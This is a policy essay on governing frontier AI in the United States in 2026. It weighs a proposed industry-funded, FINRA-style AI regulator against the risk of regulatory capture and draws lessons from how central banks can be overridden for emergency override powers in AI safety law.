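If Congress had passed the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, it would have lasted until 2035. Nine months after the vote, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. By then California and New York had adopted frontier safety laws that the moratorium would almost certainly have made unenforceable. Congress could have responded by repealing the moratorium, but its members would have had to agree on a new law, and Congress had still not passed one on frontier safety by late November 2026.

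The best argument against long moratoriums is that a mistaken promise of light rules can do harm that no later law can repair, for example if a developer releases a dangerous model for anyone to download. The reply is that strict rules adopted too early also cause permanent losses. Patients may die while regulators delay a useful medical model, and audit costs may prevent small companies from ever starting, a loss that will not appear in any statistics. ARI's plan carries some of this risk because regulators could not remove a category of danger from the law even if it turned out to be harmless.

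Both arguments favour shorter promises. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that new evidence will show a rule to be badly wrong. The chance of this happening is about 14% during a three-year commitment and 40% during a ten-year one, whether the rule is too lax or too strict. A strict rule that delays a useful model usually loses a limited benefit for each month of delay, but a lax rule could allow a catastrophe that does more harm than all the good of releasing models sooner. A government should therefore be more reluctant to guarantee light rules than strict ones where the possible harm is catastrophic. That reluctance should be weaker where the worst result is a faulty product that the company can withdraw.

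Investors in a training run do not need ten years of protection if a better model will replace theirs within a year or two. The three-year limit in the June draft would have covered the working life of most such models. When it expired, the states could have regulated again unless Congress had decided otherwise.

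## The proposed industry-funded AI regulator and the risk of capture

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of almost any agency that Congress might choose to enforce a federal law on frontier AI. During 2026, a proposal to give much of this work to a private organisation won support from AI companies and parts of the Trump administration. The organisation would have some protection from the president, but the industry would fund it and help run it.

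The model for the proposed regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA (2026) says it writes rules, examines firms and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it. Lawyers call this kind of body a self-regulatory organisation. Congress has also used the model for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing.

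### From an April article to a stalled order

Mark Thomas, a law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed an industry-funded AI regulator in April 2026. Part of the structure already existed in the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members and included every major developer except xAI. But according to Lawfare, the forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

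Google adopted the idea in June and called its version a "FARO". It wanted the rules to cover foreign models too, and eventually for each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, with independent technical experts on its board. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to sell a model in the United States.

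Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the version of the report in Claims Journal, the new regulator would answer to the SEC, and both Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its standards. Officials had not settled how to fund it, what tests it would run or how the SEC would oversee unlisted AI companies. The administration then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the draft had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

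President Trump chose a looser arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it therefore cannot compel companies to do anything.

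Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton knows the FINRA model well because he used to chair the SEC. However, the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Hassabis had wanted the new standards body to be working before the end of the year, but by early December there was no sign that this would happen.

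### Who would control the regulator

The most detailed plan is still *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). It would require any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, to join the regulator. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. The supervising agency would set the membership threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favor.

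| Decision | Who would make it | Who could block or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing an independent board member | A majority of the industry members and a majority of the independent members | The supervisor, by veto |
| Removing a board member | The board | Nobody else |
| Adopting a rule | Technical staff draft it and the board approves it | The supervisor, who must approve it and could edit it |
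| Setting the budget | The organisation | The supervisor, within limits in the statute |
| Ruling on a contested violation | Adjudicators within the organisation | The board, then the supervisor, then a federal court |

Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and all would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Developers would elect the industry members jointly, which would make it harder for any single company to push through rules that favour it.

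If the organisation failed to write a rule the supervisor had requested, the supervisor could impose its own. Thomas expects developers to prefer writing the rules themselves, so this threat should keep them doing so. The supervisor could also punish developers directly and penalise the organisation for neglecting its duties.

A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the regulator, so that no AI developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. If computing companies took in $300 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $300 million, and half of that would pay for 150 such engineers. The EU's AI Office offered salaries of at most about $120,000 in 2025.

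Frontier models, including those that developers use only internally, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. Examiners would also audit how companies select data, train models and monitor them after release. The examiners would normally try to get companies to fix problems and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor.

Under this plan, a developer could not gain an advantage by skipping tests that its American competitors had to pass. Anthropic said it dropped its implied promise to pause partly because it feared such competitors, and a rule that covered them all would reduce that fear.

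### A board the president cannot dismiss

Thomas argues that choosing a supervisor for its formal independence no longer makes sense, since a president can control any agency. The independence would come from the organisation's board, whose members the president could not remove. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation because it has the most relevant expertise.

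Wilf-Townsend makes a related argument for private auditors. A president can give an agency instructions every day, but has fewer chances to interfere with an auditor whose licence comes up for review every few years. Independent auditors could also help the public judge an official's claim that a model is too dangerous to release. With the June export controls, outsiders had to choose between trusting evidence the government had not disclosed and trusting the company's self-interested reply.

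Some states are trying out private oversight. Illinois has annual audits, and Connecticut's new law creates a pilot programme for state-approved private organisations that assess AI systems. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a "regulatory market", in which such organisations would compete for work.

Neither design removes the president's influence. Under Thomas's plan, the president could tell the supervisor to reject every strict rule or every board candidate known for toughness. The supervisor could also rewrite existing rules, though only after public comment and with reasons that a court could review. The board would therefore protect the rules mainly against sudden changes.

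The Constitution makes it difficult to give the board more freedom. Courts apply a private nondelegation doctrine, which stops private bodies from making binding rules without government approval. Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation argues that even FINRA is unconstitutional (Morgan, 2026, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*). The history of securities regulation also suggests that a private regulator's freedom may not last. In 1975, according to the Cato Institute, Congress responded to failures of self-regulation by giving the SEC more power over private regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions.

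Wilf-Townsend accepts that complete independence is neither possible nor desirable, and that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public agency. The larger doubt is whether the regulator could resist pressure from the industry. Companies and their allies asked for most of the changes that weakened AI rules in Europe, California and New York, and voters asked for none. A board the president cannot dismiss would still have to deal with those companies every day.

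### How an industry wins over its regulator

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries usually get the regulation they want because they care about it more than anyone else does. Suppose a testing rule costs one developer $200 million and is worth $2 to each of 200 million people. The public gains twice as much as the developer loses, but each person's share is too small to justify hiring a lobbyist.

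Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. Stigler noted that companies often want regulation that keeps competitors out, and a large AI developer might welcome expensive tests that a start-up could not afford. For this reason, Thomas wants start-ups that are developing new models to count as members.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a regulator who may learn something about a company that legislators cannot see. The regulator can report it or hide it in return for a favour. Suppose an examiner discovers that an AI model has failed a test, and hiding the result would save the developer 50. The developer might hint at a future job, but favours are an inefficient way to pay, so each 1 it spends is worth only 0.2 to the examiner. The developer can therefore make silence worth up to 10 to the examiner, and legislators have to make honesty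 worth at least that much, perhaps by paying for discoveries or checking some of the results.

They can also reduce the 50. A developer that can repair a model and resubmit it has less to gain from a hidden result than one facing a permanent ban. Laffont and Tirole conclude more generally that the threat of capture is a reason to lower the stakes for companies. Thomas's preference for fixing problems over punishing them would do this, though a penalty that is too small may not persuade anyone to follow the rules.

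Officials can favour an industry without being promised anything in return. They may depend on companies for data, hope to work for them later or come to see problems as the companies' engineers do. These risks are unusually high in frontier AI because few people outside the companies can test the strongest models. An examiner who has spent years at a developer may be the best person for the job but also the most likely to accept the developer's assumptions.

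Barkow (2010) argues in *Insulating Agencies* that the usual legal protections from a president do little to limit industry influence, and that designers should also consider where an agency gets its money, whether its staff can move to the industry, and whether it can produce and publish its own information. A private AI regulator starts from a worse position on these points than most public agencies.

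### What happened with electricity, banks and polluters

In some American states voters elect the commissioners who set electricity prices, and in others politicians appoint them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, used several decades of state data and found that elected commissioners made decisions more favourable to consumers, including setting lower prices.

Besley and Coate's explanation is that voters choose a governor on many issues at once, and electricity prices are rarely the most important. A governor can therefore appoint commissioners who please the utilities without losing many votes. Where commissioners are elected, candidates have no other issue to run on. AI is similar to electricity because most voters want stricter rules but few choose a candidate for that reason. Besley and Coate's result suggests that moving the decision further from voters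 could weaken the rules.

However, low prices do not always mean good regulation. Elected commissioners may also be quicker to exploit a power company that has already built its plant. Appointed commissioners depend on a governor or a legislature, so the study compares two kinds of political control and cannot show how a body protected from both would behave.

Evidence from banking suggests the opposite. Many American banks with state charters alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how two regulators treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient.

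Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones because of the prospect of industry jobs. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some also had fewer resources. Federal examiners were apparently stricter because they were further removed from local concerns, which supports the case for insulation. An AI regulator might similarly be lenient because its staff worry about national competitiveness, even if none of them wants a job at a developer.

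But banks can influence their federal regulators. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. If they acted against 20 out of 1,000 banks that did not lobby, they would act against about 11 out of 1,000 similar banks that did. The banks that lobbied were also riskier and performed worse, so greater safety does not seem to explain the difference.

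Lambert tried to rule out other differences between the banks as explanations for the gap, but no statistical correction can do this completely. The banks might also have persuaded members of Congress to pressure the regulators, in which case more protection from politicians would have helped. But the main federal bank regulators do not rely on Congress for annual funding, so financial independence alone was apparently not enough.

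The clearest evidence on private auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Wilf-Townsend cites as a warning. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator at 473 plants for two years. For about half of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.

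Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that private auditors can do honest work if the companies they inspect do not choose them, pay them or escape later checks. Because it changed several things together, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

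This result favours Thomas's levy over any system in which developers hire their own auditors. Credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The September accord lets AI developers keep their audit results private, so outsiders cannot easily check whether an auditor is being honest.

### Industry influence on American AI policy

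*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions politicians consider.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
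| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that the United States would get no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Seventeen interviews can identify possible channels of influence but not how much each one changes policy. Experts may also notice public advocacy more easily than private information.

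The history of the FINRA proposal looks like agenda-setting. The head of one leading developer published a plan for a body that would regulate that company, arranged to promote it in Washington, and won praise from the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX. The Treasury-backed plan broadly matched that plan. But Thomas had proposed the same model three months earlier, and a company's support for the model does not make it wrong.

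People also move between the government and the industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Scott Kupor, one of the four officials Trump chose to lead the October task force, is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, served as the White House's AI adviser and still advises Trump informally. These moves do not prove capture, because a government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would have trouble finding experts.

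Political donations give companies access to elected officials, who would appoint the supervisor in Thomas's design. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman was among the executives who met Trump at the White House on the day of the accord. Protecting the supervisor from the president would make such access less valuable, but it would not reduce a developer's influence over the people who write and apply the tests.

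### Whether the safeguards would hold

Thomas answers the worry about capture by pointing to the independent majority, the supervisor's powers and competition between developers. Because a rule costs some companies more than others, at least one developer will usually want it enforced. This is plausible where companies have different strengths. Competition offers less protection when every developer finds a test expensive, since they would all gain from more lenient examiners.

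The independent majority is also less secure than it sounds. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 public members and 10 from the industry, the industry members could win any vote by persuading two public members. Under Thomas's appointment rule, five of the 10 industry members could block any new independent candidate. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but candidates known for demanding strict tests would be the easiest to reject. Congress could let the independent members choose their own successors and keep the rest of the design.

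Developers would also lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. That would keep the rules up to date, but Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that other people should check the committees' work. Thomas does plan to keep the enforcement staff separate from the staff who design the tests.

The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for defining what counts as safe, while industry money pays for shared testing equipment. This would protect the most important judgement better than Thomas's levy, because some of the largest sellers of computing power, such as Google, also develop frontier models. But governments or charities would have to pay for the standards every year, and Thomas prefers the levy partly because annual funding from Congress is unreliable.

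Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that self-regulatory bodies can be only one part of AI regulation. Steele warns in *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) that policymakers could lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Insulation makes this danger worse because it makes capture harder to undo. A government can replace the leaders of a captured agency, but it would have much more trouble correcting a private board that was controlled by industry-friendly members and had long terms and its own income.

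Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same advantages, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but objects that in practice Congress has never combined them all in one public regulator, though it has repeatedly approved them for private ones. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, which supports the idea, likewise stresses that members' fees could pay for evaluators and testing equipment while the government kept the final say. These are good arguments for using private staff and industry money, but they do not explain why developers should also have votes.

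FINRA is trying to end the public majority on its board, which Thomas calls a primary defence against capture. In 1996 the SEC found that securities dealers had gained undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, which then owned the Nasdaq stock market, and required more independent representation. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public members by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Public members would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats, not counting the chief executive's.

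FINRA says that its predecessor's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflicts behind the old rule, and that industry members would bring more expertise. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee. The SEC had not announced a decision by late November. The request shows that an AI regulator could lose its public majority if its supervisor stopped supporting that requirement, unless Congress wrote it into the statute.

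## Override powers: who may overrule an independent body

An independent body may eventually make a decision that the elected government thinks is disastrous. If the law lets ministers overrule the decision easily, they will do so before elections and nobody will rely on the rules. If ministers have no legal way to overrule it, they may attack the body itself. Several countries deal with this by letting the government overrule its central bank only in public, which makes doing so politically risky.

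### A banker who can be overruled at a price

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) starts with Rogoff's central banker, who keeps average inflation low but does too little to protect output after a shock. In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the banker but incurs a fixed political penalty for doing so.

Suppose the government loses 5 units by overruling the banker. If it considers a decision 3 units worse than its own choice would be, it leaves the decision alone, because it would lose more by overruling. It would overrule a decision that was 8 units worse. The banker knows this and would rather compromise than lose control altogether, so the banker changes the policy just enough to bring the government's loss down to 5.

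The earlier inflation example can show how often this happens. The banker gives output a weight of 0.25, the government gives it 0.5, and people expect inflation of 1. If the banker chooses inflation of π and the government would prefer π*, the government loses 1.5(π* − π)² by not overruling the banker. The banker can therefore keep inflation up to 1.83 points below the government's preferred rate without being overruled.

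| Fall in output if the bank does nothing | Inflation the banker prefers | Inflation the government prefers | Government's loss if the banker does not bend | Inflation the banker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.67 | 1.71 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3.17 |
| 15 | 4 | 6.67 | 10.67 | 4.84 |

The banker ignores the government in normal years and after a moderate shock, so average inflation stays low. The table assumes that extreme shocks are too rare to affect what people expect. If the government could overrule the banker without penalty, it would in effect set policy itself and inflation would return to 2. But a prohibitive penalty would stop anyone from correcting the banker after a very large shock, so the best penalty lies in between.

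A fixed cost deters small interventions completely. In Jensen's model, the cost grows with the size of the change, so the government still interferes a little every year.

In Lohmann's model, the central banker always gives way in time to avoid being overruled. An override power that no government has used may therefore still have influenced many decisions.

### Three central bank laws

Britain, Australia and Canada all let the government direct monetary policy, under section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959 and section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act.

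| | Britain | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury, after consulting the Bank's Governor | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | The finance minister, with cabinet approval |
| When | In "extreme economic circumstances", if the public interest requires it | When the Treasurer and the bank's board cannot agree | When the minister and the Bank disagree, after consultation |
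| What Parliament receives | The order | The order and a statement from each side, within 15 sitting days | The directive, normally within 15 days |
| How long it lasts | 28 days, or three months if Parliament approves | No fixed limit | A period stated in the directive |
| Parliamentary vote | Both Houses | None | None |
| Known use | None | None | None |

The British power looks the narrowest, although the Treasury itself decides whether circumstances are extreme. Tax Research UK's *The government can set interest rates* (2022), a blog post written as mortgage rates were rising, argues that millions of households facing unaffordable bills would be enough of an emergency. The 28 days also exclude long parliamentary breaks, so an order made just before the summer could run for many weeks without a vote. While the order is in force, the Bank's legal duty to keep prices stable does not apply.

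Australia nearly abolished the Treasurer's power to overrule its central bank. An independent review recommended abolition, arguing that the power would undermine the bank's credibility, according to The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*. The government's bill would have removed the power, but the *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* opposed this, as did the Greens. The Citizens Party (2024), a minor party, asked why removal was such a priority when no government had used the power in 72 years.

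AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reports that the Australian government agreed to keep its power to overrule the Reserve Bank. Earlier in the talks, the Greens had wanted the government to use this power to force an interest rate cut, but the government refused. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* left the power in place. The episode shows that other parties can press a government to use an override power even when it has left that power unused.

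### The Coyne affair

Canada adopted its override clause after a dispute in which the government had no formal way to overrule the central bank. James Coyne, who became the Bank of Canada's governor in 1955, kept policy tight to hold down inflation. Unemployment rose from 3.4% in 1956 to 7.2% in 1961, according to *A History of the Canadian Dollar*. John Diefenbaker's government wanted to stimulate the economy.

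Canada's finance minister, Donald Fleming, said in 1961 that the government had "no power over the Bank of Canada" and was not responsible for its actions. Five years earlier, in opposition, he had said that a government could not shed that responsibility. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos 2008) quotes both statements.

Since the government could not change the policy, it tried to remove the governor, Coyne. It objected to the Bank's directors raising his pension from $12,000 to $25,000, and on 30 May 1961 it asked him to resign. He refused. The government then introduced a one-sentence bill declaring the governor's office vacant, which the House of Commons passed on 7 July. But the opposition-controlled Senate heard Coyne's evidence and found no misconduct. Coyne treated this as a vindication and resigned.

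Coyne (1961) agreed that the government had "ultimate responsibility for monetary policy", and thought a governor who could not in good conscience carry out its policy should resign. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted on a clear procedure, and Parliament added the directive power in 1967. No minister has issued a directive, according to R Street Institute's *Central Bank Independence*.

It is still uncertain whether Coyne's policy was wrong. Siklos finds that it was too tight for about two quarters before the Bank loosened it, and calls the case against Coyne "not proven". But the dispute shows why a lawful override can protect independence. An override lets a government challenge a decision without inventing a reason to remove the person who made it. The American president has no legal power to direct interest rates, and President Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook relied on an allegation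 about a mortgage.

### What makes an override costly

A public order makes ministers answerable for the result. Australian law goes furthest, requiring the government to formally accept responsibility and publish the central bank's objections alongside its own reasons. Investors who expect higher inflation can also immediately demand more interest on government debt.

A time limit means a government faces political consequences each time it renews an override. Under the British law, if the Treasury wanted to control interest rates for a year, it would need at least four orders, and both Houses would have to approve each one for it to last the full three months. A vote matters most when the government does not control every chamber, as was the case under Diefenbaker.

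Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025), in *Don't Take It for Granted*, want Canada's finance minister to put a motion to Parliament before issuing a directive to the Bank of Canada. The opposition could then question the directive, and markets could react while the government still had time to reconsider. They also considered allowing directives only after the Bank had missed its inflation target for a sustained period, but that would require putting the target into law. An AI safety law could not copy this condition, because AI safety has no comparable target.

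It is hard to tell which of these safeguards matters most. Australia's override power has no time limit and requires no vote, yet it has also gone unused, so publicity may be enough to deter governments. But these powers may have gone unused because central banks gave way quietly, as the banker does in Lohmann's model, or because governments found easier ways to get what they wanted.

### Exemptions and emergency powers in AI law

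The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. This broad exemption has no expiry date, and a government need not publish an order to rely on it. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in cases about phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A judge could therefore ask whether a system really has no civilian use.

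The Act's procedure for urgent approval is much closer to a central bank override. A national authority can temporarily let a company supply a high-risk system before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states, and if any of them objects within 15 days, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can use a system before applying for permission, but they must stop and discard the results if the national authority refuses.

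That procedure covers high-risk systems such as those used in policing or infrastructure, and does not suspend the separate duties on developers of frontier models. A Commission that wanted to relax those duties quickly would have to enforce them less, since changing the Act takes months.

American proposals include powers to loosen rules as well as tighten them. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. The White House science office could overrule an agency that refused a waiver, and no emergency would be required. A White House memorandum of April 2025 lets federal agencies waive safeguards on their own high-impact uses of AI if the safeguards would seriously obstruct critical work.

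By contrast, emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could only restrict a model, as the June 2026 directive against Anthropic did.

### Would a rival's lead count as an emergency?

A president who wanted to suspend a testing rule might argue that China was about to overtake the United States. The wording of the law would determine whether this counted as an emergency. A general claim about competition would probably fail under the EU's urgent procedure, which requires the authority to justify an exception for a specific system. Under a clause like Britain's, a minister could simply declare the circumstances extreme.

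Lohmann's override is useful because nobody can write a rule in advance for every shock. But legislators can easily foresee that a rival may catch up or take the lead, so they should decide in the law itself whether that justifies weaker rules. If they decide it does, the rules may disappear under the pressure they were meant to withstand, and developers who expect this will prepare less.

The law should allow for real emergencies. A government might learn that a rival was about to use a model to disable its power grid, and that a compulsory test was delaying the only effective defence. But the government should have to identify the danger and the rule that stands in the way, and explain how suspending that rule would help. It could often exempt the defensive use of a model without letting the developer sell that model to the public.

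Claims about a rival's secret abilities can also be wrong. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" favouring the Soviet Union, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was ahead. A minister who wants an override should therefore not be the only judge of the evidence. Legislators with security clearance could examine it and hear the safety body's objections before the whole legislature voted.

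### Loosening and tightening

A government that overrides its central bank can push interest rates in either direction and reverse the order later. AI rules need different treatment because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A government that wrongly blocks a model can lift the order a month later, but permission to publish a model's weights is permanent in effect, even if it was granted for only three months.

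This supports making it easier to tighten the rules in an emergency than to loosen them. A minister could restrict a model immediately, subject to a short time limit and court review, but would need a legislative vote before suspending a safety duty. The law could exclude downloadable releases of dangerous models from the override altogether.

A power to tighten rules easily would also change how the safety body behaves. Like Lohmann's banker, its officials might try to head off a minister's override, in their case by making rules stricter than they thought necessary. A president could also use the power to punish a disfavoured developer. But the developer could go to court, while people endangered by a loosened rule often could not, so they need the protection of the vote more.

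### Secret reasons and quieter routes

Overriding a central bank is politically risky partly because outsiders can judge the decision. Anyone can look up inflation and unemployment and ask whether a crisis justifies the order. The evidence for an AI override might come from spies or from tests of an unreleased model, and publishing it could expose an agent or help an attacker. If the government publishes only a vague reason, voters cannot tell whether the danger is real, and if it keeps the whole order secret, they cannot punish it because they don't know the override happened.

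A government could publish which rule it had suspended, for whom and until when, while showing the evidence only to legislators with security clearance. It could release more of it later. Voters would learn less than they do from an order overriding a central bank, but they would at least know whom to question.

The larger problem is that ministers do not need the override. Suppose using it does them 5 units of harm, but cutting the safety body's testing budget does only 1. They would accept the decision that was 3 units worse for them rather than use the override, but they would cut the budget to stop it. Making the override harder to use achieves little if ministers can still easily block decisions in quieter ways. Under the proposal for a FINRA-style AI regulator, for instance, the public supervisor could veto a strict rule without declaring an emergency.

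Central banks face such risks even where their formal protection is strong. The Bank of Canada normally funds itself with interest on its bonds, but the bonds it bought during the pandemic later caused large losses. Kronick and colleagues put its negative equity at around $9 billion in November 2025. They worry that the Bank would face pressure over its decisions if it needed government money, so they want it to keep all its profits until it has made up the shortfall.

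Appointments can have a similar effect to an override power. The Australian Treasurer appoints six of the nine members of the board that sets interest rates, for terms of no more than five years. A government that stayed in office for five years could fill all six seats without overruling the board. An AI safety body would be even more exposed if only a few people had the skills to run it, because a minister could weaken it by leaving posts empty.

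Legislators can also change the date a duty begins, as the EU did in its 2026 Omnibus. That process was public and involved votes, but nobody had to declare an emergency, and the new dates did not expire automatically. A legislature must be able to amend its own laws, so no override clause can prevent it from making such changes.

The law could make indirect ways of overruling the safety body more visible by requiring the body to publish an assessment whenever the government proposed to cut its budget, left a senior post empty for several months or sought to postpone a duty. Ministers would have to reply, much as the Australian Treasurer must publish both sides' statements when overruling the central bank. A decision not to enforce a rule would be harder to expose, because there may be no order, vote or budget line to challenge.
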